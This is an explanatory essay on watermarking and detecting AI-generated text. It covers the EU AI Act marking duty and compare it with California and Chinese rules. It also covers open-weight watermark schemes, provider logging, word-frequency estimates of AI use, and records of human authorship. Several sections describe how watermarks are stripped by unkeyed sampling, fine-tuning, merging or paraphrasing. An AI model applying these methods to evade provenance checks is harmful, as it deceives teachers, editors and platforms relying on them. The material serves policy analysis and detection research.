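Systems new to the EU market on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply with the marking duty at once. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, added the four extra months, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

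The maximum fine for failing to mark is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. 凤凰网科技 corrects earlier Chinese reports that gave 7%. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the 7% figure applies to violations of a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on the same day.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million. If marking its text when rivals didn't would cost it 5% of its revenue, or €1 billion, that fine might not be enough to make it do so. But the law also applies to its rivals, so fewer customers can leave for an unmarked model. Authorities also have powers beyond fines. Poland's AI office, which 凤凰网科技 describes as the first national enforcement body in the EU to finish setting up, started work on October 28 and can order a company to stop using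 a system.

By the December deadline, Google was marking Gemini's text and Anthropic had extended its watermark to many older Claude models. Mistral published its scheme on the day of the deadline. OpenAI had announced a watermark for eligible EU users, but in early November Hamamoto could not confirm that it had reached individual ChatGPT users.

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission's page of November 18 lists 266, of which 103 signed the part about marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In July, shortly before the duty began, Meta announced its decision in Reinisch (2026), *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, and Google announced its own in Massin (2026), *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

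xAI, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear on the list. This doesn't exempt them or show that they leave their text unmarked, just as a signature doesn't show that a company has a working watermark. Hamamoto looked for a statement from xAI that its assistant, Grok, watermarks text and found none.

### California and China

Aaronson had hoped that California would solve the collective-action problem. The state's 2024 AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detector. The act doesn't cover text, and Aaronson says he doesn't know why. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date to August 2, 2026, the same day the EU's duty for new systems takes effect.

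China's rules cover text, but mainly through visible labels. Under its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, chatbots and writing tools must show a notice in the generated text or in the interface around it. Files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

| | EU | California | China |
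|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover generated text? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden marks | Watermark in plain text of 200 tokens or more, under the Code | In images, video and audio | In file metadata |
| Visible labels | On deepfakes and some published text | Optional for users, on images, video and audio | On generated text and other content |
| Detection | Free detector, which may be limited to experts for plain text | Free public detector, but not for text | Online platforms check files for labels |

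Readers can see a visible label immediately, without a key. But a student can copy an answer without the label, and copying it as plain text drops the file's metadata. Chinese law lets a provider omit the visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the text, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Of the three laws, only the EU's has led large providers to add a mark that normally survives copying and pasting.

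The EU also requires publishers to disclose when they use AI to write about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that edits AI-written articles can therefore publish them without a label, although the AI provider must still mark the original output.

### How far the law explains the change

The clearest evidence that the law made the difference comes from OpenAI, which marks ChatGPT's text in the EU but leaves it unmarked by default elsewhere. If better technology or a change in the company's views had been enough, it would have had no reason to limit the marking to the EU. In a note added to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI says it is extending its marking work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic gives the same reason for its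 own watermark. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Anthropic disclosed the change in a help page instead of a product announcement, which the firm reads as a sign of compliance.

Technology probably made companies more willing to watermark text. Google's trial on 20 million Gemini responses gave other companies some assurance that users wouldn't notice a watermark, and Anthropic adopted the same method. But OpenAI had a usable scheme in 2023 and didn't release it, even though it was willing to mark some content before the law required it. It had attached metadata to all of ChatGPT's images since early 2024.

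Marking spread little among large providers until the EU required it, and then it spread quickly. This supports the view that companies faced a collective-action problem, though companies that disliked watermarks would also have waited for a law. The evidence also covers only companies that want to do business in the EU, and the authorities have barely started to enforce the requirement.

### Objections to a mandate

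Some people don't want a company to alter its output for reasons unrelated to their needs. Without a mandate, they could switch to a provider that doesn't watermark its text. A mandate weakens that answer to their objection because it works by leaving fewer such providers.

Bontcheva and her fellow co-chair Dino Pedreschi defended the Code against the complaint that watermarks make writing worse. Bontcheva told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token limit with major providers, as Uuk reports. Her answer is incomplete, because a green list changes the model's probabilities in texts of any length, while a distortion-free watermark preserves them. The Code justifies the limit by how reliably a test can detect the mark, which does not guarantee that every permitted watermark preserves quality.

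Privacy questions are harder for outsiders to settle. A reader of Aaronson's blog predicted that companies would eventually put user IDs in their watermarks, whatever they promise now. Another reader asked whether different keys could reveal which accounts resell access to Claude in China. Aaronson replied that a watermark could at least include the model's name and a few more bits of information.

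A company could give every user a separate key and rarely match a text to the wrong person if it set a strict enough threshold. This weakens Goedecke's objection that a text would match several people at once. To keep the chance of any false match among 300 million users at 1%, the company would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 30 billion for each key. By the bell-curve estimate, a watermark as strong as OpenAI's would then identify the right user for 80% of unedited texts of about 1,100 tokens, or 800 words. The length needed is probably greater, because bell curves can understate how often very high scores occur by chance. Trying every key would also take a lot of computing.

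Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their watermarks can't identify users. The Code offers some protection, since signatories' detection results must include any additional information that a watermark carries. A company that hid user IDs in its watermark would break this commitment, but outsiders without the key would struggle to prove it.

Others fear that mandates favour companies that are already large. Danylo Yakymenko, commenting on Aaronson's post, warned that a cartel of American AI companies could use watermarks for regulatory and monopolistic capture. The large providers helped shape the 200-token limit, and they can more easily afford to test a watermark, run a free detector and connect it to every other provider's.

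The drafters tried to reduce this burden. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model can rely on the model provider's watermark and detector, and Google's watermarking software is free. According to the European Commission, about half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. Many small companies therefore accept the rules, but most of them don't train large language models. A new developer that trains one would have to build or adopt its own watermark, and if it released the model's parameters, it couldn't stop users from turning the watermark off.

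## Models that anyone can download and run

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI add their watermarks while their own computers draw each token. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the draw and can avoid the watermark by using ordinary random numbers instead of keyed ones, without editing or paraphrasing any text. As Christ, Gunn and colleagues explain in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, this restores the original model with no loss of quality.

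The problem grows as open models improve and spread. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) describes open models as near the state of the art. Many people who want to avoid a watermark don't need the best model. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could satisfy trained readers after fine-tuning. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) put the number of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, at almost 200,000 in early 2025, with over 200 million downloads. Many of these models are altered versions of others.

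To mark the text of such models, a developer has to change the parameters themselves, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text.

### Noise in the last layer

Christ and Gunn, who also helped design the undetectable watermark, worked with two other cryptographers on the first scheme of this kind with a proof. A model's last layer computes a score for each token and can include a bias, a fixed number that raises or lowers a token's score in every context. The developer adds a random number to each bias and keeps the list of these numbers as the key. Adding 0.5 multiplies a token's weight by about 1.65, and subtracting 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.61. To test a text, the developer adds up the random numbers for the distinct tokens in it. The total should be around zero for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

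An attacker who wants to cancel the noise must shift all the biases in the opposite direction, but doesn't know which direction that is. With *n* tokens in the vocabulary, a blind shift typically moves the biases only 1/√n of its length along any particular direction, or 1/224 for 50,000 tokens. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark from the biases takes a change nearly √n times as large as the mark. A change that large should ruin the text.

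The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess for the original biases is the marked biases, and that the errors in this guess are distributed like the noise. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases, and that at many positions in the text several tokens have similar probabilities. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, consider these assumptions strong and the proof only partially rigorous.

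The assumption about the attacker's knowledge fails for most current models. Gloaguen and colleagues note that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so the developer must add them, and a user can switch them off. The user also knows that the original biases were all zero, so they can read the key directly from the downloaded file.

In experiments with OPT, a family of older open models, the test caught at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens when the watermark noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 or more. Responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens were excluded. Christ and colleagues then tried to remove the watermark by adding more random noise to the biases. With the strongest watermark they tried, adding noise twice as large as the watermark reduced a quality score from about 60 out of 100 to zero, but the test still caught at least half of the responses. Random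 noise is a crude attack, and they did not try fine-tuning.

### A mark protected by a hard problem

Abdalla and Vershynin add fresh noise to the token scores at every step. Most of it is ordinary random noise, but it also includes a small shift, up or down, on a secret set of *k* tokens. The key records the ordinary part of the noise at each position. The tester looks up the recorded value for the token at each position in the text and averages these values.

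The guarantee depends on the shift being hard to find. With unlimited computing power, an attacker would need roughly k × log(d) samples of the noise, where *d* is the size of the vocabulary. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, any practical method needs roughly k² samples, so an attacker whose text provides fewer can't learn the shift in a reasonable time. For k = 100 and a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker would need about 1,150 samples with unlimited computing power and 10,000 with a practical method, ignoring constants. Abdalla and Vershynin prove that any bell-curve approximation the attacker can learn stays at a total variation distance of at least 0.4 from the true scores.

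This limits what an attacker can learn about the noise, but a user who runs the model may not need to learn anything about it. Downloaded parameters are fixed, so something outside them has to supply new noise at each step, and the user could leave it out. Abdalla and Vershynin don't explain how to build the noise into the parameters, and they report no experiments. For now the scheme is a mathematical result about hiding a pattern, and developers can't yet release it with a model as a watermark.

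### What happens when people alter the model

People who download models often change them for reasons unrelated to watermarks. They compress a model to fit on a cheaper computer, fine-tune it for a subject, or merge two models by blending their parameters. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether marks survive such changes in Llama-2-7B, using 100 texts of 200 tokens for each case. Besides the noise on biases, they tested a mark that a model learns by imitating a copy with green lists, and GaussMark, which adds keyed noise to parameters the model already has. These are the detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%:

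| Change to the model | Learned green lists | Noise on biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per parameter | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Compression does little harm to the watermark because it is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning on web text trains the model to predict unmarked writing, which gradually removes the watermark. The results after training on mathematics look better partly because the test texts were news, and the watermark weakened more on mathematical text.

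More thorough training on marked text can help a mark survive fine-tuning. In an experiment with GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues increased this training from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at 1% false positives was 63%, up from 47%. A model trained on marked text from the start still had a detection rate of 91% after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 48% for the standard method. Doing this for a large model would be expensive.

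Several newer schemes try to improve on these results. *MarkTune* (2025) uses the score from GaussMark's test as a training reward and reports detection close to that of sampling-time watermarks at similar text quality. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) watermarks models that process each token with only a few of their many specialised parts. Its test still caught 60% to 66% of texts after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, and about 80% after a different model was trained on the watermarked model's output.

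*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes the large table of numbers that turns a model's internal state into token scores, so that the model favours a blend of several green lists. The blend depends on the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to call up a similar one. There is no extra component to switch off. Without any later changes to the model or text, the test caught at least 99% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. After another model paraphrased the texts, the test caught 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B.

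OpenStamp's test compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the original, so the developer must keep the original secret and run the test for everyone else. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked parameters are already public. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the typical score of an unmarked text depends on where the text came from, so OpenStamp lacks a major advantage of other watermarks, a single threshold that guarantees the same false positive rate for all writers.

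They also fine-tuned the marked Llama model to follow instructions, as developers commonly do. The test still caught every news text, but only 70% of answers to instructions, which are closer to what people ask an assistant to write. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, used shorter texts of 64 tokens and a small amount of fine-tuning on web text:

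| Change to the model | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% |
| Compression to 8 bits per parameter | 95% | 86% |
| Removal of 30% of parameters | 91% | 86% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning | 29% | 12% |

The fine-tuning used about two million tokens, or roughly 15 novels' worth of text. It made the models slightly better at predicting news text. Shekhar and colleagues also derived a formal limit on how often the test could miss a marked text, but the limit was 100% in every case, so it guaranteed nothing.

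The mark was weaker after fine-tuning but still present. AUROC was 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral, and the fixed threshold was so strict that none of 500 unmarked texts from either model crossed it. If scores follow bell curves, a threshold with an actual false positive rate of 1% would have caught about 67% of the marked texts for Llama and about 41% for Mistral. Further fine-tuning could presumably lower these detection rates.

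Merging may be easier for a watermark to withstand. Scharff and colleagues report that Hugging Face has over 40,000 merged models, and most of their makers probably had no interest in removing a watermark. During training, Scharff and colleagues repeatedly blend the marked model with its unmarked original in random proportions, and adjust the marked model so that the blend still produces marked text. With one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Merging two fine-tuned versions produced a model with a stronger watermark than either had alone. But fine-tuning alone still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects.

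Removing a mark from a model's parameters also has a wider effect than removing one from an essay. A student who edits a ChatGPT answer has to edit the next one too, but someone who fine-tunes the mark out of a model can do it once and share the unmarked version with everyone.

### What the EU asks of developers who release models

The EU's marking duty applies to providers of AI systems, such as chatbots. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model must therefore mark its output, but a developer that releases only the model can choose whether to follow the Code of Practice. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage such developers to build in a watermark and supply a detector before release, though the Code defines "encouraged" as optional.

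Signatories to the Code must normally forbid users to remove metadata markings, but for models under free and open-source licences, a note in the documentation is enough. The rule covers only metadata, which plain text can't carry. The Code also bars signatories from releasing or promoting tools meant to get around the marks. This might cover a model fine-tuned to lose its watermark, but it doesn't bind people who haven't signed.

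Gloaguen and colleagues named Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as the leading open models in early 2025. Of the companies behind them, only Meta has signed the part of the Code on marking.

### Whether partial coverage is worth having

Commenters on the forum post *Watermarking considered overrated?* disagree about what this gap means. One calls watermarking a lost cause because anyone who wants to avoid a mark can use an open model, even if only to paraphrase marked text. Another expects that much spam comes from unsophisticated people who wouldn't remove a watermark even if spam filters checked for it.

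Some evidence suggests that many people don't try to avoid detection. ICML's hidden instructions caught some reviewers, and one NeurIPS track rejected many submissions after screening them with Pangram. These cases can't show how many others avoided detection. But OpenAI's survey suggested that a watermark would push some ChatGPT users to an unmarked rival, and an open model can be that rival even if every large company marks its text.

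Suppose that 900 of 1,000 machine-written essays come from services that watermark their text, that nobody edits the essays, and that the tests catch 95% of the watermarked ones. Teachers with access to every test would find 855. If 30% of the students who used those services switched to unmarked models, teachers would find about 600. That is a large drop, but the watermarks would still be useful.

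The detection rate can fall sharply if one person produces most of the text with an open model. If a spammer adds 9,000 posts written this way, the tests find only 855 of 10,000 machine texts, or less than 9%, even though nearly all users are still on marked services. A school cares about how many students it can catch, while someone filtering web pages for training data cares about the share of text. Neither commenter gives figures for how much text comes from open models. Download counts aren't enough to work this out, because one copy may produce nothing and another millions of pages.

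Some uses of a watermark don't require wide coverage. Another commenter suggests that a provider could check customers' inputs for its own watermark. If one account's output kept appearing in another account's input, the provider could link the two accounts and notice that somebody had split up a harmful automated task to hide it. This would work whether or not open models are watermarked, though summarizing the text with a weaker model might remove the mark.

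Style detectors can be trained to recognize text that watermarks can't cover, because anyone can download an open model and generate as many training examples as needed without asking its developer. Retraining on such examples restored detection for Muse-Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model. Detection of text from open models may therefore depend more on style than on watermarks, although it could be hard to keep up with thousands of altered versions.

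### Access for researchers

*Watermarking considered overrated?* raises the concern that watermarks give companies a reason to keep their models secret. A user can avoid a watermark without having the model's parameters if the provider reveals the model's original probabilities for the next token. The user draws a token with ordinary random numbers, sends the longer text back, and repeats. Safety researchers may need these probabilities or more detailed access to a model, so a company would have to limit who could do such research to protect its watermark. The paper argues that this harm outweighs the benefit of watermarking.

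The author adds that a mark built into the parameters could remove this concern. Current versions would only partly remove it, because a little fine-tuning can make them undetectable by the test. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their parameters private, so they might not open their models to researchers even if they gave up watermarks.

The argument is strongest if a watermark is useful only when nobody can avoid it. A provider that accepts partial coverage can give researchers the access they need, because a few hundred people able to produce unmarked text would make little difference to a service with millions of users.

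## Other ways to establish where a text came from

The claim that detection will depend on watermarks also requires that no other method would work. One alternative is logging, in which the provider stores the model's answers and searches them for a match to the text in question.

### Searching the provider's records

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of search in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The software compares a submitted text with every stored answer and reports a match if the closest one is similar enough. A standard search-engine formula based on shared words gave the best results. A paraphrase keeps many of the original's words, so it should still resemble its source.

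In one test, a program reworded and reordered 300-token answers by GPT-2. At a false positive rate of 1%, a green-list watermark test caught 56% of the paraphrases, and a search of 3,000 stored answers caught 98%. In a larger test, with 15 million stored passages by another model, the search caught 97% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80% of those in the style of Wikipedia. With only a million stored passages, the rates were 98% and 90%. The search caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the text was only 20 tokens long, but the rate levelled off at around 50 tokens, well below the 200 at which the EU's Code starts to require a watermark.

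A real provider's records would be much larger. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month in 2023 and that a month's answers would take up 5 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard disk. Storage is a minor obstacle, but accuracy may be a bigger one, because every stored answer is another chance for a human text to match by accident. To keep the total false positive rate at 1% with two billion answers on record, accidental matches could occur only about once in 200 billion comparisons. If the detection rate for the Wikipedia passages kept falling by about 10 points with every 15-fold increase in the records, it would be about 63% at two billion. A provider could improve accuracy by searching only the weeks in which someone could have generated the text.

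Outsiders can't easily test a search on that scale, since generating a billion answers would have cost about $1 million at 2023 prices. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can cut the accuracy of such a search by 75%, though the texts may lose their original meaning in the process. The published evidence seems to have changed little since 2023. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still cites earlier research when it recommends stored outputs as a defence against paraphrasing.

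Harel-Canada and colleagues' editing experiments suggest that a text can still resemble its source after its watermark is gone. But their judge only had to choose between two originals, and picking the right one out of billions would be much harder.

### False matches and privacy

Predictable wording can cause false matches in a search of the model's recorded answers, as well as causing watermark tests to miss generated text. Suppose an answer consists of ten choices, each with as much entropy as the word after "The weather was". A typical answer of this kind has a probability of about 1 in 185,000. If 185,000 students have asked the model the same homework question, its records will contain about one copy of that answer, and a student who writes the same words without help will match it. A search that also has to catch paraphrases must accept looser matches, which makes false matches more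 common.

Models can also recite famous texts from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, and a search of the records would then attribute Lincoln's words to the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well to identify these cases. Proofreading causes a similar problem. If a student pastes in an essay and the model returns it with two commas moved, a watermark test will probably find nothing, but a search of the records will find a nearly perfect match. Storing what users typed would show that the student had supplied the text, but it would further reduce users' privacy.

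Checking text against stored conversations poses a greater privacy risk than watermarking, which doesn't require the provider to keep them. Even a detector that answers only yes or no could help someone check a guess about what another user had generated. Krishna and colleagues recommend limiting access to the detector to trusted users, such as teachers, and restricting the number of queries.

Tim McCormack, a reader of Aaronson's blog, proposed a more private version. The provider would cut each answer into pieces and store only a digest of each piece, a short code that is always the same for the same text. Anyone could then look for copied pieces without seeing the answers. But changing one word changes the digest of its piece, so this wouldn't catch thorough paraphrases. Another reader, Danylo Yakymenko, asked what would stop Anthropic from adding the digest of any text it liked. A provider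 that holds a watermark's secret key could likewise put the mark on text its model never wrote.

### Why a log still needs the provider

The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved doesn't cover a search of a log of the model's output, although Krishna and colleagues say their results contradict it because the quality of the model's writing makes no difference to a search. The limit concerns a tester who knows only how people and models tend to write, and a log gives the tester extra information, just as a watermark key does.

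Only the provider can supply that information. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, notes that any detector of this kind also needs someone to keep it running if the developer goes out of business. A log covers one company's models and misses text that people generate with open models on their own computers. The first draft of the EU's Code required logs or fingerprints "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields, but the final version makes them optional.

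### Measuring AI use across a collection

A journal may want to know how much its authors use AI without having to judge any one of them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated this from word frequencies. In an invented example, the word "pivotal" appears in 1% of sentences by people and 9% of sentences by models. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new collection, the models' share is

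(3% − 1%) / (9% − 1%) = 25%

The real method uses many words at once and finds the share that best explains all the sentences together.

Liang and colleagues took the human frequencies from papers written in 2020 and generated machine text for comparison. They tested the method by mixing known amounts of machine text into papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true amount. They estimated that by September 2024, models had substantially changed 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% of those in mathematics abstracts.

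Estimates of the share of LLM-assisted text depend on which models and prompts researchers use to generate their comparison text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies that put the share in the same set of computer science abstracts at 35% and 18%. Small estimates can also result from error in the method. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) puts the share in LinkedIn job postings at about 3%, but in one check on consumer complaints, the method reported 1.8% when the true share was zero.

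In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated how many biomedical abstracts were written with help from language models, without needing samples of machine-generated text. They borrowed their method from studies that compared deaths during the COVID pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They used word frequencies in abstracts from 2021 and 2022 to project what the frequencies in 2024 would have been without language models. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected, which suggests that models were used on at least 5.2% of all abstracts. Combining many such words raised the minimum to 13.5%.

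Holzwarth and colleagues found a way to get closer to the true share. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33%. Even if models put "these" into every abstract they worked on, a third of those abstracts would have contained it anyway. To add 17 points, models must therefore have worked on at least 17/67 of all abstracts, or 25%. With a set of words so large that almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, this minimum should be close to the actual share. These are the estimates for 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, most of them from before ChatGPT:

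| Text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A paper counts towards these figures if a model helped with any part of it, even if only to polish the wording. Holzwarth and colleagues took random 255-word passages from the December papers and estimated that models had worked on 68% of those from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections.

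All of this assumes that, without AI, people's vocabulary would have kept following its earlier trend. Holzwarth and colleagues' method recovered the right share to within two points in simulated data, but the simulation supplied the human word frequencies, so it didn't test this assumption. For one set of words, 83% of full papers contained at least one of them in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, which led to an estimate of 68% for AI use that year. If people had picked up these words from AI-generated text, so that 90% of unassisted papers contained at least one, a rough calculation puts the estimate at 50% instead.

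People may also avoid words that readers associate with AI. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) found that some of these words became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others continued to spread, so researchers have to keep their word lists up to date. Surveys give some independent support for the high estimates. In one that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, over 70% of respondents said in mid-2025 that they used language models to help with writing.

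Outsiders can make these estimates without help from AI companies, as long as they have enough older text of the same kind. The method requires a difference between human and machine writing, but a very small one is enough when comparing a million papers.

Counting the words that models overuse can't show whether a model worked on any particular paper, as Kobak and colleagues acknowledge. It would also be unfair for an editor to treat those words as a sign of misconduct, because the accusations would fall mostly on people who write in a second language, many of whom may only have wanted help with their English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped with 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere.

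### Evidence that a person did the writing

Writers can also collect evidence of their own work, such as drafts, keystroke logs, or a digitally signed record from their word processor. Honest writers have a reason to keep this evidence because it supports them, whereas someone who wants to pass off a model's text as their own has a reason to remove its watermark.

Some cameras sign their photographs. EFF, a digital rights organisation, argues that publishers want to keep the signature because it helps to show that a picture is real, but that a missing signature doesn't show that a picture is fake, because most cameras will never add one.

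A missing record of the writing process is stronger evidence of AI use when more honest writers keep such records. Suppose students write 900 of 1,000 essays themselves, a model writes the other 100, and none of those 100 has a record. If half of the honest students keep records, 450 honest essays have none, and a model wrote only 18% of the essays without a record. If 95% of the honest students keep records, that figure rises to 69%. A school might then treat a missing record as suspicious, which would put pressure on everyone to accept monitoring, give students who use AI more reason to fake a convincing record, and still be unfair to the 45 honest students without one.

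Keystrokes can help show who was typing. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes a program that compares the typing patterns behind two essays to decide whether the same person typed both. The researchers built it using essays from people who had taken a test more than once. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it misjudged 4.7% of pairs typed by the same person and 4.7% of pairs typed by different people. Such a program could catch a student who had someone else take the test, but not one who retyped a model's essay. Condrey (2026) concludes in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that typing rhythm can confirm that a person used the keyboard, but not that the person came up with the text.

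A better record would connect the timing to the content. A second paper by Condrey (2026), *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measured whether people type more slowly where the text is more complex. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.55 when they were composing and below 0.15 when they were copying. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company in this field. The data came from existing collections, and the people copying text presumably had no reason to disguise that they were copying. Even a perfect test of this kind would miss a student who took the argument from a model and then composed the sentences unaided.

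Keystroke logs also reveal a lot about the writer, including abandoned sentences and, in some cases, patterns that could identify them elsewhere. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. This could protect the writer's privacy, but the proof would be no better than the log at showing where the ideas came from.

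A supervised exam gives stronger evidence, because the school can stop students from using language models while they write. A student could still memorise a model's essay if they knew the question in advance. Supervision also doesn't suit work that takes months to write, such as a dissertation or a novel.

An oral exam tests whether students understand what they handed in. A student who had a model write an essay and then studied it carefully might pass, while a nervous student who wrote every word might do badly. If the teacher cares about understanding rather than authorship, passing the first student isn't necessarily a mistake. The main drawback is time, since examining 150 students for 20 minutes each would take 50 hours.

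All of these methods need the writer's cooperation, and most also need a school or publisher to organise them. A record of the writing process has to start before the writing does, so it can't help with an existing web page or anonymous review.

### What is left of the claim

Provider records disprove the strong claim that only watermarks could work, although the accuracy of a search at the scale of ChatGPT is uncertain.

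The weaker claim, that detection needs help from providers, holds when someone has a single finished text, can't question or observe its author, and can no longer rely on style detectors. A conference organiser with a suspicious peer review could be in that position. A teacher who can supervise the writing or question the student has other options. A researcher who wants to know how quickly AI use is spreading doesn't need to identify individual texts.
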